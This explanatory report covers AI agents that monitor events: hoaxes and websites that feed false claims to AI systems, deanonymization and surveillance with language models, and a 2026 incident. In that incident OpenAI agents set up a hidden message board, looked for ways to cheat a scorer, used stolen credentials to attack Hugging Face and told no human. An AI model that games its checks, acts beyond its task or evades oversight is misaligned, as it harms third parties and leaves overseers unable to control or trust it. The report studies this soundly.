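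Some traders blamed automated trading. A program that scanned headlines for alarming words could have sold at once, and a second program could have sold because the price was falling, without any contact between the two. Even a person who suspected a hoax had a reason to sell if they expected others to believe it, which is the coordination motive in Morris and Shin's model.

DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports that the false message never appeared on the AP's own news wire, so a trader with access to the wire could have found a strong reason to doubt it within seconds. An AI agent could make the same check today, but if the report were true, an agent that checked first would sell later and at a lower price than one that didn't. Competition can therefore discourage traders from checking, even though they would all be better off if everyone did.

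### Websites that feed false claims to AI systems

An attacker can now mislead agents without taking over a famous account, because agents also read obscure websites. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported on Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites had few human readers, which suggested that their real targets were search engines and AI systems. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims from the network, and they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers.

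Other researchers found much less of a problem. In a study published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025, they tested four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. The chatbots mostly referred to these sites where better sources were scarce. NewsGuard's results were worse partly because some of its prompts presented the false claim as true or asked for help spreading it. Full Fact's more recent test was also fairly reassuring on this point.

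Scarce sources also helped a false claim spread in February 2026, when the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that praised his talent for eating hot dogs and cited a championship that didn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude wasn't. Hardly anyone else had written about hot-dog eating among technology journalists, so no other page contradicted his.

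These tests used chatbots, but the problem could be worse for agents that monitor events, because reliable sources are scarce in the first minutes after almost any event. A false page about the port that appeared at 2.15 am would have had little competition until the harbour authority published its notice at 3.00. An attacker could also prepare the page in advance and wait for a storm.

### Why repetition is not confirmation

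Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion at the port tonight, and a report of an explosion is 20 times as likely when there has been one as when there hasn't. One report raises the probability to about 2%. Three independent reports raise it to about 89%, because each multiplies the odds by 20. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, the probability stays at about 2%, because they would exist whether or not the first report was true.

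Likewise, the 4,000 people who shared the hoax message added no evidence of an explosion, and a thousand agents add none by posting a claim they all found on one website. Their posts do show that the claim has spread, which is useful for predicting what other traders will do.

Language models make copied claims harder to recognise. Software can easily group thirty identical news stories, but an agent may reword or translate a claim. A claim can also return to its source. For example, one agent posts a rumour on a shared message board, a second summarises it on a website, and the first finds the website in a search and treats it as independent confirmation.

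To prevent this, agents would need to pass on the origin of a claim along with the claim. A useful post would include who observed the damage, when, and whether the posting agent has seen the original photograph or only read about it. The recipient could then count observers instead of posts. An attacker can invent an observer, but inventing three who have reliable records and no connection with one another takes more work.

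### Varying the models and the sources

Using different models partly remedies model monoculture. When Begin and colleagues compared four families of small models, the average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent agents, compared with 1.4 at a correlation of 0.68.

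Giving ten copies of one model separate roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, achieved almost as much. It reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44, with no sign of a loss in accuracy. Raising the randomness of the model's answers to the highest setting reduced the correlation to 0.21, but accuracy fell to 62%, compared with about 70% at ordinary settings.

Buying models from several companies may not add much variety. In Ross and colleagues' first experiment, which used seven models, those from different companies were at least as alike as those from the same company. Kim and colleagues found a difference between companies in much larger samples, so seven models may have been too few to show it. But even very different models can make the same mistake if they all read the same false report.

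Varied sources are a more direct defence against false reports. In Morris and Shin's model, more precise private information always brings the group closer to the truth, even when more public information would do harm. For a network that monitors the port, private information could come from a camera on the quay or a phone call to the engineer. But such information costs money, and Morris and Shin note that agents have less reason to pay for it when the public signal already determines most of what everyone does.

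A sensible compromise is to pay for extra sources only when a mistake would be expensive. For example, the freight company's agent could require a second source with a different origin before it books forty lorries without asking the manager.

### Random delays and trading halts

Agents can also act at different times. If a million agents each waited a random time of up to 30 minutes before acting on a report, they would place about 556 orders a second, compared with almost 17,000 a second if they all acted within one minute. The delay also leaves time for corrections. The AP disclosed the hoax within ten minutes, by which time no more than about a third of such agents would have acted, and the rest could have cancelled their orders.

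A random delay doesn't help if the agents never look for a correction. It can also fail if early orders push the price down and the waiting agents treat the fall as confirmation. Any single trader can gain by skipping the wait, so a voluntary delay would probably not last in a competitive market, and the exchange would have to impose one. Delaying a flood warning by even ten minutes could lead to deaths, so random delays suit purchases and trades better than emergencies.

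Stock exchanges already have a stronger tool, the trading halt. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% it ends for the day. A halt gives people time to check whether the news is true. But the 2013 hoax lowered the Dow by less than 1%, too little to trigger a halt, and prices recovered without one.

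Very short trading halts can help stop automated selling. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. The pause was long enough for buyers to return, though too short for anyone to investigate a rumour, and the contract's price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

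A badly designed trading halt can make selling worse, because traders who expect one hurry to sell before it begins. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016, with a pause after a 5% fall and an early close after 7%. The market closed early twice in the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the rules. Fast agents could make such a rush worse, since each would know the threshold and could calculate how close the market was to it.

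No exchange controls the market for lorries, so nobody could halt trading after a false report about the port. The haulier could protect itself by limiting how many lorries customers can order from its agent each hour, or by asking for a deposit. A deposit would also give the freight company's agent a reason to check the harbour authority's website before ordering.

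## How agents coordinate through messages

Agents that react to the same news can all hire lorries at once without exchanging messages, but they need messages to agree that one will call the port while another looks for warehouse space. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents used messages to divide up the work of attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to attack it or to work together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the episode from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

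### How the message board attracted agents

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag, and an automatic scorer would check the result. The test's developers had unintentionally made this impossible in an estimated 30–40% of the tasks, because the flaw did not give access to the flag.

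OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate. At 23:00 UTC on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message asking others for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Agents with impossible tasks tended to look in the same places for a way to cheat, so they came across the messages. Some messages were about their own tasks, because OpenAI had given the same task to several agents. Within an hour of the first message, an agent posted an idea on the board for producing the flag for any task without using the flaw.

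New agents needed little explanation to understand messages that look cryptic to people, perhaps because about 95% of them were copies of one model working on similar tasks. OpenAI described this research model as "highly persistent" and did not intend to release it. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched, no more than 6% if there were at least 20,000. Many came from new launches on 10 and 11 July, so the board's growth does not reflect its appeal alone.

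| Kind of post, 7–13 July | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 | 50% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 26% |
| Results | 6,716 | 9% |
| Files | 5,161 | 7% |
| Coordination, such as assignments and requests to wait | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 | 4% |

These counts leave out about 75,000 entries that the investigators could not classify, probably mostly pieces of files. Only about one post in twenty was explicitly about coordination. Ordinary questions and answers can also coordinate work, because an agent that reads that an approach failed can try another without being told to.

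### One coordinator and its assignments

About ten hours after the board opened, another agent arrived with the same task as the founder. It had much more of its computing budget left, so the founder sent it a file of notes and asked it to continue the work. The new agent, which the investigators call PHASEONE[big], became the board's main organiser. It wrote in its reasoning, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything."

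PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board during its active periods. Its share fell from roughly 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators became busier. Recipients often split their work and passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big], though with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be between 17% and 48%. Delegation can extend a coordinator's reach. If a coordinator gives jobs to ten agents and each passes parts to three others, its ten messages result in forty agents working.

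PHASEONE[big] did not control who could read the board or post on it, and other agents led the later attack on Hugging Face. Removing PHASEONE[big] would therefore probably not have stopped the group.

Most of its assignments concerned a check that did not exist. The agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained their flags, but OpenAI's scorer did not. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents could have achieved a perfect score by submitting the flags they had worked out early on. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for a way around the imaginary check. The board helped the mistake persist, because newcomers read about the check there before they had looked into it themselves.

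The agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied, and it is unclear how much their coordination helped or distracted them. But a board allows some experiments that a lone agent can't do. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never learns how the scorer treated that answer. Several agents arranged for information from their final submissions to reach the board, where others could use it.

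### Rules for working together

Agents that share files can easily ruin one another's work. To prevent this, they adopted a few standard words. Agents used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a plan, and the "owner" of a file or job was the agent responsible for it.

In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner, agent B, did not respond. Agent D had a copy but held off uploading it because only B was supposed to write to that location. D looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D.

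The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none of them replied. Another found that somebody had overwritten shared work despite its HOLD.

The investigators traced how one convention, the personal mailbox, spread. The first agent to create a mailbox did so on 9 July but never received a message in it. About five hours later a second agent created one, apparently independently, because the board's list of messages had become too long. It told other agents how to use its mailbox, and some did. About eight hours after that, another agent examined a newly created mailbox and copied what it called "this new convention". That agent's mailbox eventually collected 124 entries.

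Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically. Nineteen of them published keys and sent 429 signed messages, less than 1% of all messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had the authority to give orders. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

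These rules mostly governed how the agents worked together, not whether they should be doing the work. When one agent obtained credentials for a cloud service, it noted that nobody had posted a HOLD on the board and treated this as permission to look at what the credentials unlocked. The rules did restrain the group in another case, when an agent asked for consent before emailing the owner of a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

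### Why some agents risked their own task

Some experiments could end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing, and the results would help only other agents. PHASEONE[big] assigned recruiters to find volunteers who had little budget left. Many agents described themselves as "poisoned" because they had seen their flag through cheating and expected the scorer to fail them for it.

Volunteering cost these agents little. Suppose an agent has a probability p of passing, and an experiment would destroy that chance but raise the chance of each of N others by d. If it gives each of their passes a weight w relative to its own, it should volunteer when

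w × N × d > p.

If the experiment would raise 300 agents' chances of passing by one percentage point each, an agent with a 5% chance of passing should volunteer when w is above about 1.7%. An agent with a 60% chance would need a w above 20%. A slight willingness to help others is therefore enough to get volunteers among agents that expect to fail.

Some of the agents' written reasoning resembles this calculation. One hesitated because it had a very large budget left, but decided that its prospects were probably "near zero" and agreed to the experiment. The agent that had first proposed such experiments called off its own experiment minutes before submitting. It estimated that the risk to its task might exceed 20%, while the benefit was below 5%.

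Agents also used social pressure. When one agent tried to postpone an experiment it had promised to do, a second agent reminded the first that it was already poisoned and that the result could save hundreds of others. The first agent then decided to go ahead, although the investigators could not confirm that it did the experiment. Agents learned from failures too. After a volunteer went silent during one experiment, others told everyone not to repeat it.

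Direct trades were rare, and the investigators noticed no free riding. This may be because almost every member was a copy of the same model. If one copy is inclined to help, the others probably are too. A network of agents from rival companies could not rely on this shared inclination.

### From a shared problem to an attack

The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found login credentials for the site and posted them on the board. Early the next morning it found a way to obtain private data from the company's servers. After a second agent confirmed that the method worked, hundreds of agents abandoned other projects. Among 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, participation in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. In total, about 700 agents took part.

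An AI model labelled the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, though the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. Ninety-seven agents mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 mentioned task solutions or the records of other agents. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others. Most agents therefore seem to have joined because the discovery looked useful, without waiting for an order.

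Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. At least one refused to take part for ethical reasons, but such concerns rarely changed what agents did. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so.

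Many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

The agents shared a task and a channel but were not monitoring world events, so the incident is evidence about the effects of linking agents rather than of monitoring. The closest they came to joint monitoring was a log of unexplained restarts of the software environments they ran in. One agent inferred a regular schedule from two waves of restarts and persuaded others to hurry their experiments before the next wave, which did not arrive when predicted. In a network that monitors ports and markets, many agents could similarly change their timing because of one agent's forecast from little evidence.

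### How reliable the investigation is

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they investigated and could remove non-public information from their report. They investigated seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour, but not how training had produced it or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. They accepted no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They could not test the research model itself because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident.

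OpenAI gave the investigators more data over time. On their second visit, the transcripts they had covered only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. The final set was much more complete. In a random sample of 100 messages, 99 came from agents whose transcripts were in that set.

A bigger weakness is that they analysed most of the material with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, because there was far too much for three people to read. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, which may have made them look more cooperative or less deceptive. The figure of 1,200 agents comes mainly from a simple text search, so it depends little on the model's judgement. The figure of 700 attackers and the claims about motives depend on it more.

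### The German wiki

Agents had already been leaving one another messages on the public internet. On 11 May, automated accounts began to edit DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that people had almost stopped using. Lacsina reports in *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* that by mid-June the accounts were posting answers to web-search questions that agents had to solve within a time limit. The activity continued into July.

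The wiki's administrator thought the pages were spam and deleted about 100 a day. Agents were creating about 400 a day at the time, so the total still grew by roughly 300 a day. One agent noticed that the administrator was deleting pages alphabetically and told readers where to find a backup page. The agents were reacting to an outside event, but one that affected their own message board.

On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company says the episode was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack.

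Much of the detail comes from independent researchers, who reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. They counted more than 15,000 edits, while SiliconANGLE reports about 17,000 posts. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, the researchers linked the accounts to OpenAI because about half of the usernames referred to the company, much of the traffic came from a Microsoft cloud service it sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees later visited the wiki. The usernames alone would be weak evidence, since anyone can choose any name. OpenAI's acknowledgement makes the link much stronger, but it does not establish that every edit came from its agents.

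Volunteers have since looked for other boards, and had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Fortune (2026) reports that one was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents made nearly 30 edits. Most of the finds are small, and the volunteers usually can't tell which company was running the agents. One volunteer searched for the odd names and repeated phrases from DseWiki. Searching this way can uncover more boards used by the same agents, but volunteers can also mistake imitators for those agents. At the time of Axios' report, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

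Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved in the Hugging Face attack had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May, which gives some support for the broader pattern.

### Why the agents cooperated

Impossible tasks explain much of the July incident, because they gave agents a reason to cheat, and the search for a way to cheat led them to the board. OpenAI also found that its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time and computing power to spend on a task that might be impossible, Fortune (2026) reports. But agents can start such a board without an impossible task. On the German wiki, they exchanged answers to questions that at least some of them had solved, and the time limit alone gave them a reason to share.

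Training that rewards persistence is another plausible cause, since an agent that gives up easily would not have spent days on a hopeless task. OpenAI's name for its research model suggests that the model is persistent. But the model's 95% share of the participants doesn't show that persistence made agents more likely to join, because OpenAI has not published how many agents of each model it launched. If the research model also accounted for 95% of the launches, its agents were no more likely to join than those running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

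Persistence alone would not lead an agent to help others to its own detriment. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents may have carried this habit over to unfamiliar agents, or they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. Obedience would be a different problem from generosity, because an agent that obeys any confident message would also obey an attacker's. Researchers could distinguish the two by phrasing the same request as an order in some runs and as a description of another agent's problem in others.

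Michael Morris, who studies how human groups form shared norms, offers a broader explanation in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (2026). He argues that the agents behaved as a tribe rather than a swarm. Members of a swarm, such as ants, respond to their neighbours. People in a tribe also imitate their peers, copy members with prestige and preserve the group's traditions, which builds up a culture over time. The spread of mailboxes and D's use of an earlier case to decide how long to wait both fit this description.

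However, ownership, holds and signatures are also standard practice in software teams, and language models learn from text about software. The agents could have reproduced these practices without developing them the way a human culture would. Morris goes further than the evidence when he writes that the agents were becoming conscious of themselves as a community. They used words such as "collective" and "peers", but any language model can use such words without being conscious.

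Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 472* (2026) that more capable agents will increasingly create their own communication systems, which could help them develop goals that their makers don't want. The two incidents are a good reason to watch for this. But both involved the same company's agents and happened within a few months of each other, so they can't show how the behaviour changes with capability.

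### Experiments on conventions and cooperation

Neither incident had a control group, so experiments are a better guide to what causes coordination. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents at random and rewarded them for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and did not know that it belonged to a larger group. The whole population still settled on one name, which shows that a convention can arise without a leader or any wish to help others. When a large enough minority insisted on a different name, the rest switched to it.

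Cooperation is harder when each agent gains by taking more than its share. Piatti, Jin and colleagues tested this in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) with five agents that fished in a simulated lake. The lake held up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the agents left doubled every month. If each agent caught 10 tonnes, 50 would remain and grow back to 100. If each caught 12, the stock would fall to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, and the agents would empty the lake in the third.

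Across this and two similar scenarios, even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to one another, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. These models are two years old, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current agents. The benefit of talking is more likely to have lasted, because agents can't agree on a limit if they have no way to discuss it.

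Companies already use planned coordination for ordinary work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that splits a research question among several others and combines their findings. The system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's own test. But it used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, so some of the gain may come from the extra computing rather than from teamwork. Teams built for useful work can also misbehave. Clark reports that agents DeepMind assigned to maths problems started "cheating and counter-cheating".

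*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team and found that the benefit of using a team depended heavily on the task. A team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate parts. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39–70% worse than a single agent.

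The freight company faces both kinds of task when the port closes. Several agents can search for lorries, warehouse space and alternative ships at the same time, because none of these searches has to wait for another. But a single agent may be better than a team at arranging the journey, because the collection time depends on which ship has room, and the customs papers depend on both.

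## How monitoring events becomes monitoring people

Some of the earliest news of an event comes from people who happen to be there. On the night of the storm, the crane driver posted his photograph twenty minutes before the harbour authority published its closure notice. An agent would have to follow his account to get the same lead next time, and would then collect whatever else he posts about his shifts, family or employer. Software can turn these incidental posts into a file on him in five steps: collection, record matching, identification, inference and continued watching.

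### From a photograph to a file

Suppose the crane driver posts under a made-up name, and the port's operator wants to know who published the photograph. The operator's agent first saves the picture and the account's older posts, which may go back years. It then matches records, joining entries from different collections that seem to concern the same person. The angle of the picture suggests it was taken from a particular row of cranes, and the operator's roster lists who was working there.

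The agent has identified the account's owner once only one person fits all the clues. Perhaps 400 people work at the port, 30 of them drive cranes, six of those were on duty that night, and one of the six keeps racing pigeons, as the account's owner does. No single fact would identify him. About 28 independent clues, each fitting half the population, are enough to single out one person among 300 million.

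Many real clues narrow the list much faster. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known results from before language models. Postcode, birth date and gender single out 87% of the US population, and four places and times single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

A model can also infer things that the crane driver never published. From his complaints about sore hands and unpaid overtime, it might conclude that he is ill and wants to join a union. Finally, the operator can have the agent check his account at every heartbeat, which turns a search for the source of one photograph into surveillance with no obvious end. If the roster was out of date, the file describes the wrong man, and whatever the agent later collects about him will seem to belong there.

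### What language models change

For decades, computers have matched records that have fixed fields, such as a name and a date of birth. Ordinary writing was much harder to use because somebody had to read it. A language model can take a post complaining about night shifts and the view of the breakwater, and extract a job, a working pattern and a location. It can do the same with a million other posts, in dozens of languages.

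Lermen and colleagues point out that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, so the main change is in cost. If an investigator costs $50 an hour and needs three hours to identify the owner of an account, a million accounts would take $150 million and about 1,700 investigators working for a year. The researchers' agents cost $1 to $4 per account, or $1–4 million for a million accounts. People who wrote under pseudonyms had relied on nobody being willing to spend three hours identifying them.

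### Naming the people behind pseudonyms

Lermen and colleagues tested how well this works on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The links let the researchers verify who the users were without exposing anyone who was trying to hide. After the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, an agent with web search tried to identify each person. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess for almost all the others. That is a recall of 67% (the share of people it correctly identified) and a precision of 90% (the share of its guesses that were right).

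In three larger tests, the AI method and an older statistical method matched profiles within a fixed set of candidates. The table shows how many people each method found when the researchers required 99% precision.

| Test | People to match | Candidates | Recall with AI | Recall with the older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles and Hacker News accounts | 987 | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
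| Comments by the same Reddit users, at least a year apart | 5,000 | 10,000 | About a third | Near zero |
| Film opinions by the same users in different Reddit communities | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |

The film test was the hardest because the profiles contained only opinions on films. Even there, people who mentioned more films were much easier to find. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

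The researchers also tried the method on real interviews. Anthropic had published 125 partly redacted conversations with scientists about their use of AI, and 33 of the scientists had talked about their past research. The agent appeared to name nine of them correctly and two wrongly. The researchers judged these matches by hand and could not confirm them.

These results probably overstate the danger to a careful person. Someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn isn't hiding, and may have left many more clues than a whistleblower would. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for ordinary accounts.

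One of their claims about wrong guesses goes further than the data allow. They report that if only one account in 10,000 had a match among the candidates, the method would still find about 9% of the people who can be found, at 90% precision. To do that, it could wrongly name someone for only about one unmatched account in a million. The test included about 5,000 unmatched accounts, and even zero errors among them would be compatible with an error rate of up to 0.06%. At that rate, precision would be about 1.5%, so nearly every name would be wrong.

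Someone looking for a critic or a former partner may find a list with some wrong names good enough, even though the people wrongly named could be harmed. Websites can make such searches harder by limiting bulk downloads, and AI companies can watch for misuse. But Lermen and colleagues doubt that the companies will catch much of it, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching.

### Governments and companies that combine records

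Several governments have bought or planned systems of this kind. In April 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement awarded the software company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, which combines records to help officials choose whom to deport and track who has left the country. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to look for apparent support for Hamas in the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders.

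Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations, according to a March 2025 investigation by The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call. That September, Microsoft stopped providing some services to the unit after the same outlets reported that the unit kept vast numbers of recorded phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned accounts that seemed to be linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and flag travel by Uyghurs. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone built the system.

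Companies supply much of the data used to monitor people. The US Federal Trade Commission said the data broker Gravy Analytics claimed to process over 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion phones and other devices. In January 2025 the commission finalised an order that bans the company from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics and churches, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

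Screening whole populations for suspects has the same base-rate problem as screening for disease outbreaks. A system that screened 300 million people with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 300,000 of them.

A narrow search can do far better. London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras to compare passing faces with a list of wanted people. In the year to September 2025, it scanned more than three million faces and counted ten false alerts. The police set a strict threshold for matches, and officers check each alert before they approach anyone. But eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, and the count doesn't include wanted people the cameras missed.

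### Agents that report on their owners and bystanders

A data broker sees where a phone has been, while a personal agent may read its owner's email, calendar and messages. Linked agents can pass this private information to each other. While arranging a meeting, the port engineer's agent might mention the engineer's doubts about a weld to the insurer's agent because they seemed relevant. Shapira and colleagues recorded cases in which OpenClaw agents disclosed sensitive information to people other than their owners.

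An agent could also deliberately report its owner. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its user. When it had suitable tools and instructions to act boldly, it sometimes emailed the press or the authorities. Many people would welcome such a report about a poisoned water supply. But a monitoring agent draws many conclusions from incomplete evidence, and it might report a mistaken one to the police before its owner had a chance to correct it.

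Bystanders have even less control, since they never chose the agent. If a friend writes to the engineer about her illness, his agent reads the message too. Suppose one person in ten carries an agent that listens to conversations. At a table of ten people, the chance that at least one of them has such an agent is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Someone who refuses to own an agent would still be within range of one at most large dinners. Guests could ask others to put their phones away, but they would need to know that an agent was listening.

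### What the operator of millions of agents can see

If the freight company, the haulier and the car maker all use agents from one provider, the provider may hold information that none of the three would tell the others. It could learn from one agent that the gearboxes will run out on the fourth day, from another that forty lorries are idle, and from the third how much the freight company is willing to pay. By combining these facts, it could predict the price of a lorry before any of its customers could, and trade on the forecast or sell it. This risk follows from the provider's position, and no provider is known to have done this.

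Providers already analyse conversations on a large scale. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the advertisements they see, though not at first in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. The same year, OpenAI's researchers published a study of how people use ChatGPT, for which software classified over a million messages without any person reading them. This protected individual users from snooping by employees, but OpenAI still learned things about its users as a whole that nobody else could check.

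This view is more valuable during events. In a bank run, the operator could see how many customers had asked their agents to move money, hours before the bank published anything. The operator could then warn the regulator or sell the bank's shares. A government could get the same information with one court order to the operator instead of thousands to individual customers, and thieves would need to break into only one place.

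An operator can instead run the model on the customer's own equipment or encrypt the records so that only the customer can read them. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for US national security agencies, has a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores. Such privacy also keeps the operator from seeing misuse, since the logs that would help it investigate a rogue agent can also describe the agent's owner.

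### Effects on speech

People may stop saying things long before anyone punishes them. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic American intelligence agencies were collecting. Reading these articles was legal. The drop is good evidence that publicity about surveillance changes behaviour, though other news in the same weeks may have contributed.

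More recent evidence comes from American universities. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston found that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for deportation because of their pro-Palestinian speech. Noncitizen professors had told the court they stopped protesting or publishing on the subject. They mainly feared deportation, not the software, so the case can't show how much of their silence was due to AI. But cheap monitoring makes the threat of deportation credible to people who would once have been too obscure for officials to notice.

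This also makes the monitoring less accurate. If crane drivers learn that the port's operator traces photographs, they will stop posting them, and the agents that follow the port will have to wait for the harbour authority's notice.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disputed who decides how the military may use AI on Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow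 "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless by itself, he argues, but AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but thinks that some domestic surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up.

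The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. The department said it objected to a supplier having a veto. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later argued that the military needs full access to any model in its sensitive systems and that control belongs to the president and the department, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the department's position, argues on practical grounds in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that commanders face uncertainty if a company reserves control over lawful uses of a system they depend on.

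Much of the disagreement is about what counts as mass surveillance. If an agency may lawfully buy location records for millions of people and have a model search them, a contract that allows all lawful uses permits this, whatever the department currently intends. But a ban on "mass" surveillance leaves room for argument about where mass surveillance begins. An officer who wants to search purchased records for a suspected spy's contacts could reasonably worry that the model's supplier would object.

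On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. The Defense Department relied on two laws, so the case went to two courts, which reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

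On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether the department's concern was reasonable. A model that might refuse to work during an operation could count as a risk even if its maker meant no harm. The judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one government agency. The dissenting judge thought this law, like the first, required a malicious motive.

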